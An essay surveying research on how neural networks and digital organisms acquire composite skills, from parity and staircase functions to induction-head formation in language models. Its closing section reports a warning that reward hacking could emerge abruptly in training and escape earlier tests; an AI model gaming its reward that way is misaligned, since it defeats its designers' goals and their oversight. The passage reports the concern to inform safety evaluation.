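Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, studied digital organisms, which are short computer programs that copy themselves. Each program is a loop of instructions taken from a set of 26. Copying replaces, inserts or deletes an instruction about once in every four or five copies of a 50-instruction program. Up to 3,600 programs share a grid, where each new copy overwrites its parent or one of its parent's neighbours. Programs with more processor time make more copies, so they spread.

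Every population started from a 50-instruction ancestor that could copy itself but do nothing else. A program earned extra processor time if it read two 32-bit strings and output the result of a logic function such as AND or OR. An output with even one wrong bit earned nothing. The hardest of the nine functions was EQU, which outputs a 1 wherever the two strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ. The only logic instruction was NAND, which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1. EQU takes at least five NANDs, and the shortest program Lenski and colleagues could write for it had 19 instructions.

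The reward doubled with each NAND operation a function needed, from a twofold speed-up for the simplest functions to a 32-fold speed-up for EQU. Lenski and colleagues then changed which functions earned a reward.

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
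| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The middle row covers all 36 ways of leaving out one or two simpler functions, with ten populations for each. EQU evolved at least once in each of these environments, so no particular simpler function or pair was necessary. The drop from 46 to 34 per cent could be due to chance.

The populations in the last row failed even though they tried more programs, an average of 21.5 million different ones compared with 12.2 million when all the functions earned a reward. Both numbers are tiny next to the 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of 50 instructions. Fifty failures make a success rate above about 6 per cent unlikely, but they don't prove that EQU never evolves without rewards for simpler functions.

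In one population, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. But 22 of those 35 also served simpler functions. All but one of the newly evolved instructions among the 35 had appeared before any program performed EQU, and a single mutation then completed the function. Someone who saw only the finished program might conclude that its parts were useless alone.

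Rewards for simpler functions made the search much shorter, but some steps still depended on chance. No single mutation could give the ancestor even the simplest logic function, so the first few instructions had to come together without any reward. In the population just described, the mutation immediately before EQU had destroyed the NAND function and cut the program's expected rate of reproduction by more than half. When Lenski and colleagues reversed this harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. The same was true of a harmful mutation in two other populations.

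### Whole mutations and gradients

A mutation replaces one whole instruction with another, and selection favors the new program only if it reproduces faster. Gradient descent can use improvements far too small to notice in the network's answers, such as the faint signal from an untrained attention head. A program with an almost finished EQU gets no such signal. We would therefore expect gradient descent to succeed without rewards for simpler skills more often than the digital organisms did.

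One advantage of evolution is that a population can keep a few badly damaged programs for a while, and one of their descendants may turn out better than any of the others. Gradient descent with very small steps never raises the loss, so it can't pass through a worse network to reach a better one.

The difference between the two methods disappears when the mutations are tiny. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, considered a single network that mutates by adding a small random number to every weight. The numbers have a standard deviation of σ. If the loss falls, the network keeps the mutation. If the loss *L* rises by ΔL, it keeps the mutation with probability e^(−βΔL), where β sets how strict the selection is. Random changes point uphill as often as downhill, but selection rejects more of the uphill ones, so on average the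 weights move downhill. For very small mutations, each weight *w* follows

dw/dt = −(βσ²/2) · ∂L/∂w + random noise

This is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus noise that averages to zero over many runs. The proof doesn't require a population, but it doesn't cover populations whose members interact or mutations that change a network's structure. Replacing a whole instruction in a digital organism is not a small change of this kind, so the result doesn't show that the digital organisms are equivalent to a neural network.

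A more abstract link concerns which functions each method can find. In 2009 Leslie Valiant defined a formal model of evolution in which random mutation moves between candidate functions and selection depends on how well they perform. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) describes Vitaly Feldman's theorem that evolution in this model can efficiently reach exactly the classes of functions that a learner can efficiently learn from correlations between the correct output and test functions it chooses. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) extends the equivalence to targets that change over time.

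With a squared loss, the correct output affects the gradient only through correlations of this kind. A product of many bits is hard for both evolution and gradient descent because no product of fewer bits correlates with it. The comparison between them is therefore useful for identifying which tasks need rewarded intermediate steps, but much less reliable for predicting how long a search takes or whether a harmful step can help.

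### Sixteen bits in four groups

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, ran a similar test on neural networks. The input has 64 data bits, 16 of which matter, divided into four groups of four. It also has four control bits, which show which groups count. When one control bit is on, the correct answer is the parity of that group's four bits. When all four are on, it is the parity of all 16 bits. Michaud and colleagues call the four-bit tasks atomic and the 16-bit task composite.

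Forty networks, each with two hidden layers of 128 neurons, trained on an equal mixture of the five tasks. Within two billion examples, 27 learned the composite task, and most of those needed only about 200 million. The networks learned the atomic tasks before the composite one. Another 40 networks trained on the composite task alone, and none learned it within two billion examples.

Each training step contained 2,000 composite examples, with or without the atomic tasks. The successful networks usually needed about 20,000 steps, while the networks without atomic tasks still failed after a million. Because the composite examples were the same, this is a cleaner test than Reddy's experiment with fewer labels, where removing a simpler reward also changed the harder task.

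The failure is expected, because by the earlier estimate of n^(k−1) examples, sparse parity on 64 inputs needs about 260,000 examples with four hidden bits and about 10²⁷ with 16. The mixture's success is more informative, because it shows that training on four-bit tasks can make an otherwise infeasible 16-bit task learnable.

Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first hidden layer computes the four atomic parities and the second computes the parity of those four results. The network would then only have to learn a four-bit parity of values it already computes, rather than a 16-bit parity from scratch. To see whether depth helped, they also trained networks with a single hidden layer on the mixture.

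| Hidden layers | Weights | Networks that learned the composite task |
|---|---|---|
| Two of 128 neurons | 25,602 | 27 of 40 |
| One of 128 neurons | 9,090 | 19 of 40 |
| One of 361 neurons | 25,633 | 16 of 40 |

The deeper networks also learned much faster, and the result for the wide single layer suggests that this isn't because they have more weights. Yet even the shallow networks did far better with atomic tasks than the deeper ones did without them. A network with one hidden layer can't compute four parities in one layer and combine them in the next. A likely explanation is that training on the atomic tasks gives large weights to the 16 of the 64 bits that matter, and that the composite task can then use the same neurons.

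Even with rewards for the simpler parts, 13 of the 40 deeper networks failed to learn the task in time. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so luck in the initial weights or the sampling affected which networks succeeded. Michaud and colleagues also warn that the task is contrived and that many useful skills don't require such broad training. A self-driving car, for example, doesn't have to learn from a large collection of text.

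### The domino effect

Skills that build on each other should appear in order, but appearing in order does not prove that one skill builds on another. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, call it a "domino effect" when one skill starts to improve only after another is fully learned. They trained a small network on three parities of a 32-bit input at the same time: x₁x₂, x₃x₄ and x₁x₂x₃x₄. The four-bit parity began to improve right after the two-bit parities reached perfect accuracy.

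This could mean that the network used the two-bit parities to find the four-bit one, or only that a four-bit parity takes longer to learn. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the third task with x₅x₆x₇x₈, a parity of the same size on four unrelated bits. The network learned this parity much later than the original one, so the two-bit tasks must have helped it learn the original.

The network had a single hidden layer of 50 neurons, which again suggests that the help came from shared weights on the right bits. Every training step used all 10,000 examples, so there was no sampling noise, and a random walk can't explain why the third skill followed the other two.

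Networks can also learn unrelated skills one after another. In another run, Liu and colleagues trained a network on two independent parities, one ten times as common as the other. The network made rapid progress on the rarer parity only after it had finished learning the common one, and the rarer one took about twice as long to learn, rather than the expected ten times.

They trace this to the optimiser. Adam behaves partly like a simpler method that moves every weight by a fixed amount and takes only the direction from the gradient. While the common task has the larger gradient, it decides the direction for almost every weight. Once the network has learned the common task, that gradient vanishes and the rare task decides instead. In a simplified model, *u_i* is the remaining error on skill *i*, *p_i* is the skill's frequency, and

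du_i/dt = −p_i u_i / (p₁u₁ + p₂u₂)

If the common skill has a frequency of 1 and the rare skill 0.1, the error on the common skill drops to a tenth after 1.1 time units, and the error on the rare skill after 1.9. Plain gradient descent, which doesn't include the division, would take 2.3 and 23 time units.

Even plain SGD learns unrelated skills in sequence if their frequencies differ. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) trained a network on five separate three-bit parities, with control bits to show which one applied. In their model, each skill grows like a product of two factors, at a speed proportional to its frequency. The second most common skill was about a third as frequent as the first, so it should take about three times as long to learn, and the fifth should take 13 times as long. Nam and colleagues fitted one constant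 to a network that learned a single skill, and the model then predicted well when each of the five skills would emerge.

A series of sudden jumps during training is therefore weak evidence for the evolutionary account. The comparison with four unrelated bits is much stronger evidence, because it holds the difficulty of the later skill constant and changes only whether the earlier skills are relevant to it.

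### A staircase and a lone product

*The staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2021) shows theoretically how much difference the simpler rewards make, by comparing functions that include simpler terms building up to the most complex one with functions that don't. In the smallest useful example, which has three bits, one network has to learn x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, and another has to learn x₁x₂x₃ alone.

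| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | x₁x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | 3 | 1 |
| + | + | − | 1 | −1 |
| + | − | + | −1 | −1 |
| + | − | − | 1 | 1 |
| − | + | + | −3 | −1 |
| − | + | − | −1 | 1 |
| − | − | + | 1 | 1 |
| − | − | − | −1 | −1 |

In the four rows where x₁ is +1, the sum averages 1, and in the other four it averages −1. A network that uses only x₁ can therefore make a useful prediction of the sum. The lone product averages zero in both halves of the table.

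With half the mean squared error as the loss, a network that outputs zero has a loss of 1.5 on the sum. Learning x₁ lowers it to 1, adding x₁x₂ lowers it to 0.5, and adding x₁x₂x₃ lowers it to 0. On the lone product, the loss starts at 0.5, and learning x₁ or x₁x₂ does not lower it.

The gradient formula from the parity networks, E[active · x_i · y], shows why each step makes the next one easier. For the lone product, the push on w₁ is E[active · x₂x₃]. In an untrained neuron with *n* inputs, the pushes on w₁, w₂ and w₃ are each only about 1/n.

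In the sum, the correct output *y* includes x₁. Since x₁ · x₁ = 1, the push on w₁ includes E[active], the share of examples that turn the neuron on, which is about ½ however many inputs there are. So w₁ grows quickly, and the neuron's activity begins to follow x₁. The push on w₂ includes E[active · x₁], which starts at about 1/√n but is ½ in a neuron that is on exactly when x₁ is +1. The push on w₃ includes E[active · x₁x₂], which is ¼ in a neuron that is on exactly when x₁ and x₂ are both +1. Each part the network learns makes the weak gradient for the next part much stronger.

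Abbe and colleagues tested a longer staircase, a sum of products of one to ten bits, on 30-bit inputs. A five-layer network learned the whole sum almost perfectly, picking up the products from shortest to longest. The same network, with the same settings, made no meaningful progress when trained on the ten-bit product alone.

A function has the staircase property if every product of two or more bits in it contains another of its products with exactly one bit fewer. Networks can provably learn such functions in time polynomial in the number of inputs, the number of products and the spread of their sizes. The proof assumes a network trained one layer and one neuron at a time, with neurons that square their inputs, so it doesn't directly cover the network in the experiment.

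### The largest leap

Real tasks may reward some intermediate steps and not others. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure the gaps between rewarded steps with a number they call the leap. The leap is the largest number of new bits that any of a function's products adds to those before it, when the products are ordered to make that number as small as possible. With *d* inputs, the number of SGD steps should grow roughly as *d* when the leap is 1 or 2, and as d^(leap−1) when it is larger.

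| Function | Leap | Growth in steps | Scale for 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | d | 100 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | 2 | d | 100 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | d² | 10,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | d³ | 1 million |
| x₁···x₅ + x₁···x₁₀ | 5 | d⁴ | 100 million |
| x₁···x₁₀ | 10 | d⁹ | 10¹⁸ |

The last column leaves out constants and logarithms, so it gives only a rough scale, but the differences are large enough to be meaningful anyway. When there are few parts, intermediate rewards are helpful but not necessary. A network can find a three-bit product without them in perhaps a hundred times as many steps. With ten parts and no intermediate reward, no realistic training run would be long enough. A single reward halfway, for the product of the first five bits, reduces the scale from 10¹⁸ to 10⁸.

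The induction circuit, with its three interacting subcircuits, is at the easy end of this scale. It also has partial signals that a lone product lacks. The theory therefore gives no reason to think such a circuit needs an earlier use for its parts, though an earlier use could still save a lot of time.

The table also suggests why a missing intermediate stage can matter so little. Removing x₁x₂ from the three-bit staircase raises the leap from 1 to 2, but the number of training steps still grows at the same rate. The digital organisms also did nearly as well when one or two simpler functions were not rewarded. The parallel is loose, because the programs could reach EQU by many routes and the staircase offers only one.

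In a simulation with 100 inputs, Abbe and colleagues trained a network of 300 neurons on a sum of four products, with 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits. The network learned them one after another, with a plateau before each drop in the loss. The longest plateau came before the 14-bit product, which adds five new bits, while the two before it add four each. The plateaus have the same saddle-to-saddle form as those in deep linear networks, and the size of the leap, meaning the number of new bits, determines how long each lasts.

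The general rule is still a conjecture. Abbe and colleagues proved a version of it for networks with one hidden layer, inputs drawn from a normal distribution, and a restricted class of functions. Their proof assumes the layers are trained separately, and it covers the full sequence of saddles only when the leaps get larger as training goes on. The rule also has exceptions for some special choices of the numbers that multiply the products, where a function with a leap of 1 takes longer to learn than the rule predicts.

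### Long chains of lookups

A shallow network can compute a parity once it has learned which bits matter. Other tasks seem to need a deep network because each operation uses the result of the one before. Suppose a text states that John is a quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday. To work out when John plays, a model has to find in the text that he is a quarterback, retrieve the fact that quarterbacks play football, and then find the day of the football game.

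Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, studied an abstract composite task called *k*-fold composition. The task uses lookup tables that map each of *N* items to one of the same *N* items, with no two items mapped to the same one. Each input contains a starting item and *k* new tables. The network also has to learn *k* hidden tables that are the same in every example. In each round, it looks up the current item in a hidden table, then the result in a table from the input. The answer is the item it reaches after *k* rounds.

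Getting partway does not help, because the tables in the input are random and the item reached after fewer than *k* rounds gives no information about the final answer. A network that knows every hidden table except one still has to guess among all *N* items.

Wang and colleagues proved that any statistical-query learner that sees only *k*-fold examples needs either at least N^(ck) queries or answers accurate to within 1/N^(ck), where *c* is a positive constant. Getting answers that accurate takes a huge number of examples. Doubling the number of rounds, *k*, squares N^(ck). The examples do contain enough information, since a learner with unlimited computing power would need only about kN · log N of them.

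Training on easier examples first removes the exponential requirement. A transformer can solve the task with log₂k + 1 layers. The first layer carries out one round, and each later layer doubles the number of rounds by joining two stretches of equal length, until the total reaches *k*. Wang and colleagues trained such a transformer on one-round examples, then two-round examples, and so on. They proved that the number of examples it needs grows at most as k⁴N⁶, apart from logarithmic factors, so doubling the number of rounds multiplies this bound by about 16.

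Wang and colleagues proved the same guarantee for training on a mixture of all the lengths, so the easy examples don't have to come first. The gradients make the layers learn in order. In the induction task, the average from an untrained layer contained a faint trace of the right answer. Here each table lists every item exactly once, so the average is the same for every input and contains no such trace. In an idealised version of the training, a layer therefore gets no gradient until the layer before it has learned its part. The examples of intermediate length then give it something to learn immediately.

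These proofs assume that part of each attention layer is fixed in advance, that training takes a few large steps, and that the answers for each length are read from a different layer. An experiment without these restrictions gave a similar result. Wang and colleagues used Adam to train a standard transformer on 100,000 examples with one, two or four rounds, and it learned the four-round task, while another transformer trained only on four-round examples did not.

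## Markov chains and language models, where parts can be useful alone

In the experiments with composite tasks, researchers chose which simpler skills to reward. Ordinary text rewards many simpler skills at once, without anyone choosing them. Under the evolutionary account, a previous-token head had an earlier use, which could be completing common phrases. Random Markov chains are a useful intermediate case because they also reward partial solutions but are simple enough to analyse.

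### Counting symbols, then counting pairs

In a Markov chain, the probability of each symbol depends only on the symbol before it. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained transformers with two attention layers on sequences made up of two or three distinct symbols. Each sequence came from a chain with its own random table of probabilities, as in the task of Nichani and colleagues.

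Suppose a sequence begins 0 1 0 2 0 1 1 0. A network could ignore the context and give every symbol the same probability. It could count how often each symbol has occurred so far. Or it could look only at what followed the earlier 0s, which was 1 twice and 2 once. If all tables are equally likely, the best estimate of the probability that *j* follows *i* is approximately

(c_ij + 1) / (N_i + k)

where c_ij is the number of times *j* has followed *i*, N_i is the number of times any symbol has followed *i*, and *k* is the number of symbols.

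| Strategy | Probability of 0 | Probability of 1 | Probability of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the context | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Count symbols | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Count what followed earlier 0s | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The networks went through these three strategies in order, and the loss dropped quickly between one and the next. By the end, the first layer attended to the previous token. The second layer attended to every symbol that had followed an earlier copy of the current one, which amounts to counting pairs. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head. Its predictions were close to the best possible.

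The first layer's learning signal depended on how close the second layer was to its correct weights, as in the transformer that started from zero weights. The first layer also temporarily favoured positions an odd number of steps back, although only the position one step back is useful in the finished circuit. Edelman and colleagues derived this preference from a simplified transformer and then found it in real ones.

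A chain with two symbols shows why. Suppose it repeats the last symbol with probability *p* and switches otherwise, and *p* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The network has to work out whether this chain tends to repeat or to alternate. Symbols three steps apart help with this, but symbols two steps apart don't, because two repeats and two switches both lead back to the same symbol. The correlation between symbols *j* steps apart is (2*p* − 1)^*j*. Once the second layer matches equal symbols slightly, the pull towards looking back *j* steps is proportional to the average of (2*p* − 1)^(*j*+1), which is 1/3 for one step, 0 for two and 1/5 for three. A first layer that looks back three steps is therefore a poor but usable substitute for a previous-token head. This makes a useful first layer easier to find by chance than the finished circuit suggests, though gradient descent finds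 one anyway.

### When the simpler solution gets in the way

The network learns to count symbols first, and this lowers the loss by itself. To test whether it also helps the network learn to count pairs, Edelman and colleagues made symbol counts nearly useless by using transition tables in which every symbol is equally common in the long run. With two symbols, a chain that moves from 0 to 1 with probability 0.1 and back with probability 0.4 spends 80 per cent of its time at 0, so counting symbols helps predict the next one. If both probabilities are 0.1, the chain spends half its time at each symbol, and symbol counts provide almost no help, although pair counts are still informative.

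In the conference version, Edelman, Tsilivis and colleagues compared a network trained only on such sequences with one trained on a mixture, a quarter of which came from a distribution where counting symbols helps. The network trained without that quarter learned much faster, even when tested on the original kind of sequence, where symbol counts are useful. The mixture also contained fewer sequences that required counting pairs, which would by itself slow learning somewhat. Edelman and colleagues conclude only that the simpler solution may delay the final one.

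Their simplified transformer suggests a reason for the delay. Both solutions use the same second-layer matrix, which scores how well the current symbol matches what the first layer wrote at each position. Counting symbols requires all the scores to be equal, while counting pairs requires a high score where the symbols match and a score of zero where they differ. The first solution therefore raises some weights that the second has to lower.

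A simpler solution supports the evolutionary account only if it makes the later one easier to learn, as the short products in a staircase function do. In Reddy's experiment, most networks got stuck when guessing a label from the context no longer worked, so the first step did help there. One possible reason for the difference is that Reddy's networks needed that step to learn how to use the labels at all, whereas copying one of two or three symbols is easy to learn.

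### Phrases before induction

A previous-token head has a more direct use in natural text. A network can predict common pairs of tokens from the current token alone, without attention. But thousands of words are plausible after "of", while one word is much more likely than the rest after "Chamber of". A head that copies information about "Chamber" to the position of "of" can improve this prediction immediately, provided the output matrix learns to use it. The same is true inside words, because tokenisers split many words into several pieces.

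*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) followed all 16 heads of a two-layer transformer through 50,000 steps of training on ordinary text. The network first learned pairs of tokens, then multigrams, which are common sequences of three or more tokens, sometimes with gaps, such as "prevent ... from". Previous-token heads developed next, followed by induction heads. This is the order one would expect from the evolutionary account.

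Wang and colleagues investigated what the heads did before they took on their final roles by measuring how much the loss rises when a head's weights change slightly. This measure is lower when there are more ways to change the weights without raising the loss. They also calculated it on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can predict only simple multigrams. A head with a high value on this text probably holds information about simple multigrams.

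At step 8,500, the heads that later became previous-token and induction heads were still helping to predict simple multigrams. As they took on their final roles, they lost more of their information about simple multigrams than most other heads did. The circuit's weights were therefore in use before the circuit existed. But the heads' earlier role may not have prepared them for the later one. Testing whether it did would require removing the reward for predicting multigrams and seeing whether induction heads form later.

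The same network contains a clearer case of parts that work alone and later combine. Heads in both layers at first memorised simple multigrams independently. Some first-layer heads then did less of this memorising and began to supply information to second-layer heads, which learned more complex patterns. Wang and colleagues call the result a multigram circuit.

One second-layer head in this circuit specialises in closing brackets and quotation marks. By the end of training, it hardly relies on the first-layer multigram heads to close a bracket with nothing nested inside it, but it does rely on them for nested brackets. When Wang and colleagues blocked what those heads sent to it, the loss on nested brackets rose. This effect appeared at about the time the first-layer heads seemed to change roles, so the second-layer head was useful before it had their help. The evidence comes from a small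 network without the feed-forward layers of ordinary transformers, though Wang and colleagues checked some of the results with other random seeds.

The two induction heads in this network formed several thousand steps apart, and the later one specialised more in code and punctuation. The earlier one already used the previous-token heads, so fewer new parts may have had to form before the later one could work. Singh and colleagues suspected the same of the heads in their image-labelling task.

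### A language model with no reward for copying pairs

Another way to test for earlier uses is to remove the reward for the finished circuit but keep the rewards for simpler ones. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) did this with a billion-parameter language model by leaving a token out of the loss whenever it completed a pair that had already occurred in the context. If "James Bond" had already appeared, for example, the "Bond" in a second "James Bond" did not count towards the loss. This excluded 31.7 per cent of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss, which also shows how much ordinary text an induction circuit could help predict.

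After 5,000 steps, an ordinary model continued a repeated sequence of random tokens with 93.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 13.3 per cent for the model without the reward. A third model, for which Şahin and colleagues left out the same number of tokens at random, reached 93.5 per cent, so the smaller amount of training signal did not cause the drop.

Some matching remained without the reward. Researchers usually measure matching with a prefix-matching score, the average attention weight that a head puts on the token after the earlier copy of the current one. In the ordinary model, the scores of 12 of 128 heads rose suddenly to above 80 per cent. In the model without the reward, only one head's score passed 80 per cent, and it rose gradually over about 1,800 steps.

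Şahin and colleagues suggest that previous-token heads have other uses, such as joining the pieces of a word, and that later heads can then exploit the information they provide. That would fit the evolutionary account well, but the altered loss also creates a new reason to match. Every token that still counts toward the loss forms a new pair with the one before it, so the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token can never be the right answer. A head can therefore lower the loss by finding that token and making it less likely. Of the ten heads with the highest matching scores, six suppressed the token they should have copied, compared with two in the ordinary model. Some of the remaining matching may have come from this side effect of the altered loss instead of from a simpler use.

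Şahin and colleagues also tested whether the initial weights already contained a trace of the induction heads. From the ordinary model at step 5,000, they took the output of a layer with previous-token heads and inserted it into the same model at initialisation. The highest matching score among the untrained heads in later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded most were among the top five matching heads at the end of training.

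This is some of the best evidence for the lottery-ticket account in a language model of this size, because it identifies favoured heads before they have learned anything. However, the advantage was very small and appeared only when a trained layer supplied the missing information. Fittschen and colleagues found that the position of induction heads varied when they changed the token vectors, tokeniser and data order. The two results are compatible if a head's advantage depends on how its random weights fit the vectors it receives.

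### The phase change and the smeared key

The classic evidence on induction heads in language models comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which analysed 34 transformers at many points during training. The researchers measured how much lower each model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th, since the gap shows how much the model gains from a longer context. The gap was less than 0.15 until about 2.5 billion training tokens, then rose to roughly 0.4 by about 5 billion and stayed there for the rest of training. A gap of 0.4 means that the model gave the right token about one and a half times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

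Induction heads formed in the same window, which for large models was the first 1 to 2 per cent of training. The final gain was about the same in models of very different sizes, except for one-layer models, which never gained much. The window did not coincide with any planned change in the learning rate or weight decay. However, all the models saw the same tokens in the same order, except in the runs with a different dataset, and this could partly explain why the timing was similar.

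To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues made them easier to build. In their "smeared key" design, each key is a mixture of the keys for the current token and the one before it:

k_j ← σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

Training adjusts the number α for each head, and the function σ turns it into a share between 0 and 1. If the share is close to 0, the key at B represents the preceding A. A query for A can then find B without a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

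With this change, one-layer models gained from long contexts for the first time, and models with two or more layers began to gain earlier. In the product model, the change removes one of the factors that have to grow together. The experiment doesn't show whether previous-token heads in ordinary models form for a simpler purpose, because the smeared key supplies their function whether or not they have another use.

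### A formula for the timing

Later researchers found induction heads forming at very different amounts of training data, from 64 million tokens to 3 billion. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, showed that most of this variation depends on two settings that engineers choose before training. If each update uses *B* sequences of *C* tokens, induction heads begin to form after about

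U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

updates. Multiplying by B · C gives the number of tokens. Here are the formula's results for four of the settings they trained with.

| Sequences per update | Tokens per sequence | Updates | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 16 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 170 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 410 million |

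The predicted and observed numbers of tokens correlated at 0.986. Model size, which ranged from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, made no significant difference. Aoyama and colleagues trained the models of up to 350 million parameters and took the larger ones from Pythia, a public series of language models with saved checkpoints.

The effect of batch size is hard to explain if noise finds the circuit. Going from 16 to 512 sequences per update makes the sampling noise about 5.7 times smaller, so a search driven by noise should need more updates, but the networks needed fewer than a third as many. Larger batches do use more text in total, so reducing the noise this way takes more data. In the last three rows of the table, the third column would be constant if only the number of updates mattered, and the fourth would be constant if only the amount of text mattered. The results fall between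 these two cases, as one would expect if every update contains a useful signal that noise partly hides. Consistent with this, the timing changed less once batches had more than 128 sequences.

Model size did not affect when the circuit formed, which counts against a strong version of the lottery-ticket account. If the circuit depended on a rare useful fragment, larger models should form it sooner, as wider networks did in the parity experiments with scarce data. Even small language models apparently have enough usable starting weights.

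Induction heads form earlier when sequences are longer. This seems to contradict the theory of Muşat and colleagues and experiments on recall tasks, where more pairs in the context delayed induction heads. Aoyama and colleagues explain that longer contexts contain more distractors, which make the right token harder to find, but in natural text they also contain more repeated pairs and supply more tokens per update. These benefits seem to outweigh the added difficulty. With 16 or fewer tokens per sequence, induction heads did not form within a billion tokens.

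### How much repetition is enough

Aoyama and colleagues then varied the data while keeping the typical word pairs of English. One quantity, which they call frequency, is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token. Another, reliability, is the probability that the repeated token has the same successor as before. Both have to be high enough. From 60 trained models they estimated the boundary as

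reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

When one token in ten is a repeat, induction heads form only if the token that followed it before follows it again at least about 37 per cent of the time. When one in a hundred is a repeat, the threshold rises to about 89 per cent. This reliability matters more than the number of repeated pairs. Data with a repeat frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 produced induction heads, while data with the two values swapped did not, although both contain equally many repeated pairs.

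One result appears to support the evolutionary account. In wholly synthetic data where, apart from the repetitions, a token didn't help predict the next one, the prefix-matching measure found no induction heads, even at the highest rates of repetition. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that a network which gains nothing from nearby tokens may not learn to use past tokens. But other measures did detect some induction-like behaviour on this data, and Nanda's small transformer learned to continue random tokens without any help from nearby ones. The comparison also doesn't isolate a use for the previous-token head. In the synthetic data where induction heads did form, each token depended on the one directly before it, so a network could learn the typical pairs without using earlier tokens.

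### Which training texts build the circuit

Regular timing does not rule out a lucky event, such as a particular text coming up at the right moment. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated how much each training sample contributed to the induction heads of four small Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters. They used influence functions, which estimate how a trained network would change if one sample had counted slightly more in training. They calculated the effect on a head's matching behaviour rather than on the loss.

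The most influential samples were highly repetitive. Many contained computer code, mathematical typesetting or tables, and some were meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". The top 10 per cent of samples accounted for up to half of the total influence. The heads formed later or more weakly when Chen and colleagues retrained the models without the most influential samples, and sooner when they repeated those samples. Removing or repeating the same number of random samples made hardly any difference. Results were similar for previous-token heads.

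The influential samples occurred evenly throughout the training data, not mainly around the phase change. Samples from well before or after the window worked about as well when Chen and colleagues moved them into it. In another run, they masked the gradients of a random 95 per cent of the samples in the window, so that these no longer affected the weights. The induction heads continued to develop, with a clear rise in their scores.

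The circuit therefore did not depend on any single text or small set of texts. Chen and colleagues describe it as forming by steady accumulation, with the jump coming once the network has trained on enough tokens. This description fits the product model.

The masking experiment is less informative about noise in general. Averaging over a twentieth of the samples makes the noise about four and a half times as large relative to the signal. The heads developed despite the extra noise, but this alone doesn't rule out that noise helped. The effect of batch size is better evidence about whether it did.

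*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) questions the assumption that a sample's influence stays the same throughout training. Lee and colleagues trained a small linear network to learn the features of plants and animals. While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, a dog example helped it learn about sparrows. Later, when it was learning to separate mammals from birds, the same example made sparrows harder to learn about. Removing an example did the most damage during the stage when its influence peaked. In language models, they also found sudden changes in influence among tokens in induction patterns.

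The two studies can be reconciled. Chen and colleagues showed that useful texts are equally common at every stage and that texts from different stages are interchangeable, but a given text can still have different effects depending on when the network sees it. In the product model, too, the same example moves the weights much more once the other factors have grown.

### Differences between training runs

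The spread of training times counts against random search here, as it did in the parity experiments. If each update had the same small chance of completing a half-formed circuit, the fastest of three runs would on average take a third of the mean time and the slowest almost twice the mean. Aoyama and colleagues trained six of their settings with three random seeds each, and the number of updates before induction heads formed varied little between seeds. The formula also fitted each set of seeds well.

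This rules out a search that waits for one rare event. A walk of many small lucky steps could still have regular timing, because the waits would average out. But then we would also expect more noise to help, and the batch-size results suggest the opposite. Chance is left with a smaller role, such as breaking ties between equivalent heads and slightly shifting when the phase change starts.

There is less evidence from larger models. Şahin and colleagues trained their billion-parameter models with two additional seeds and saw similar trends, although these runs also used different hardware and numerical precision. Barez and colleagues report that van der Wal and others compared Pythia-style training runs with different seeds and found that abilities emerged at similar stages, though a few runs differed substantially from the rest. Another comparison, of five pretraining runs, found that models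 learned frequent tokens at more consistent times than rare ones. Circuits that help predict ordinary text as often as induction does should therefore be among the most consistent across seeds, while skills that are useful for few texts may depend much more on the seed.

### Sudden but predictable capabilities

Nanda and his coauthors warned in the 2022 study that if abilities can form within a short stretch of training, as they did in the phase change, "undesired or dangerous behavior could emerge abruptly". One of their examples is reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. A test shortly before such a change might show nothing wrong.

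Barez and colleagues also argue that tests of unfinished models offer limited assurance about the final one, and that forecasts based on smaller models may miss abrupt changes. The second problem is mild for induction heads. They form suddenly, but their timing does not depend on model size, so training a 50-million-parameter model gives a good estimate of when they will form in a model more than a hundred times larger.

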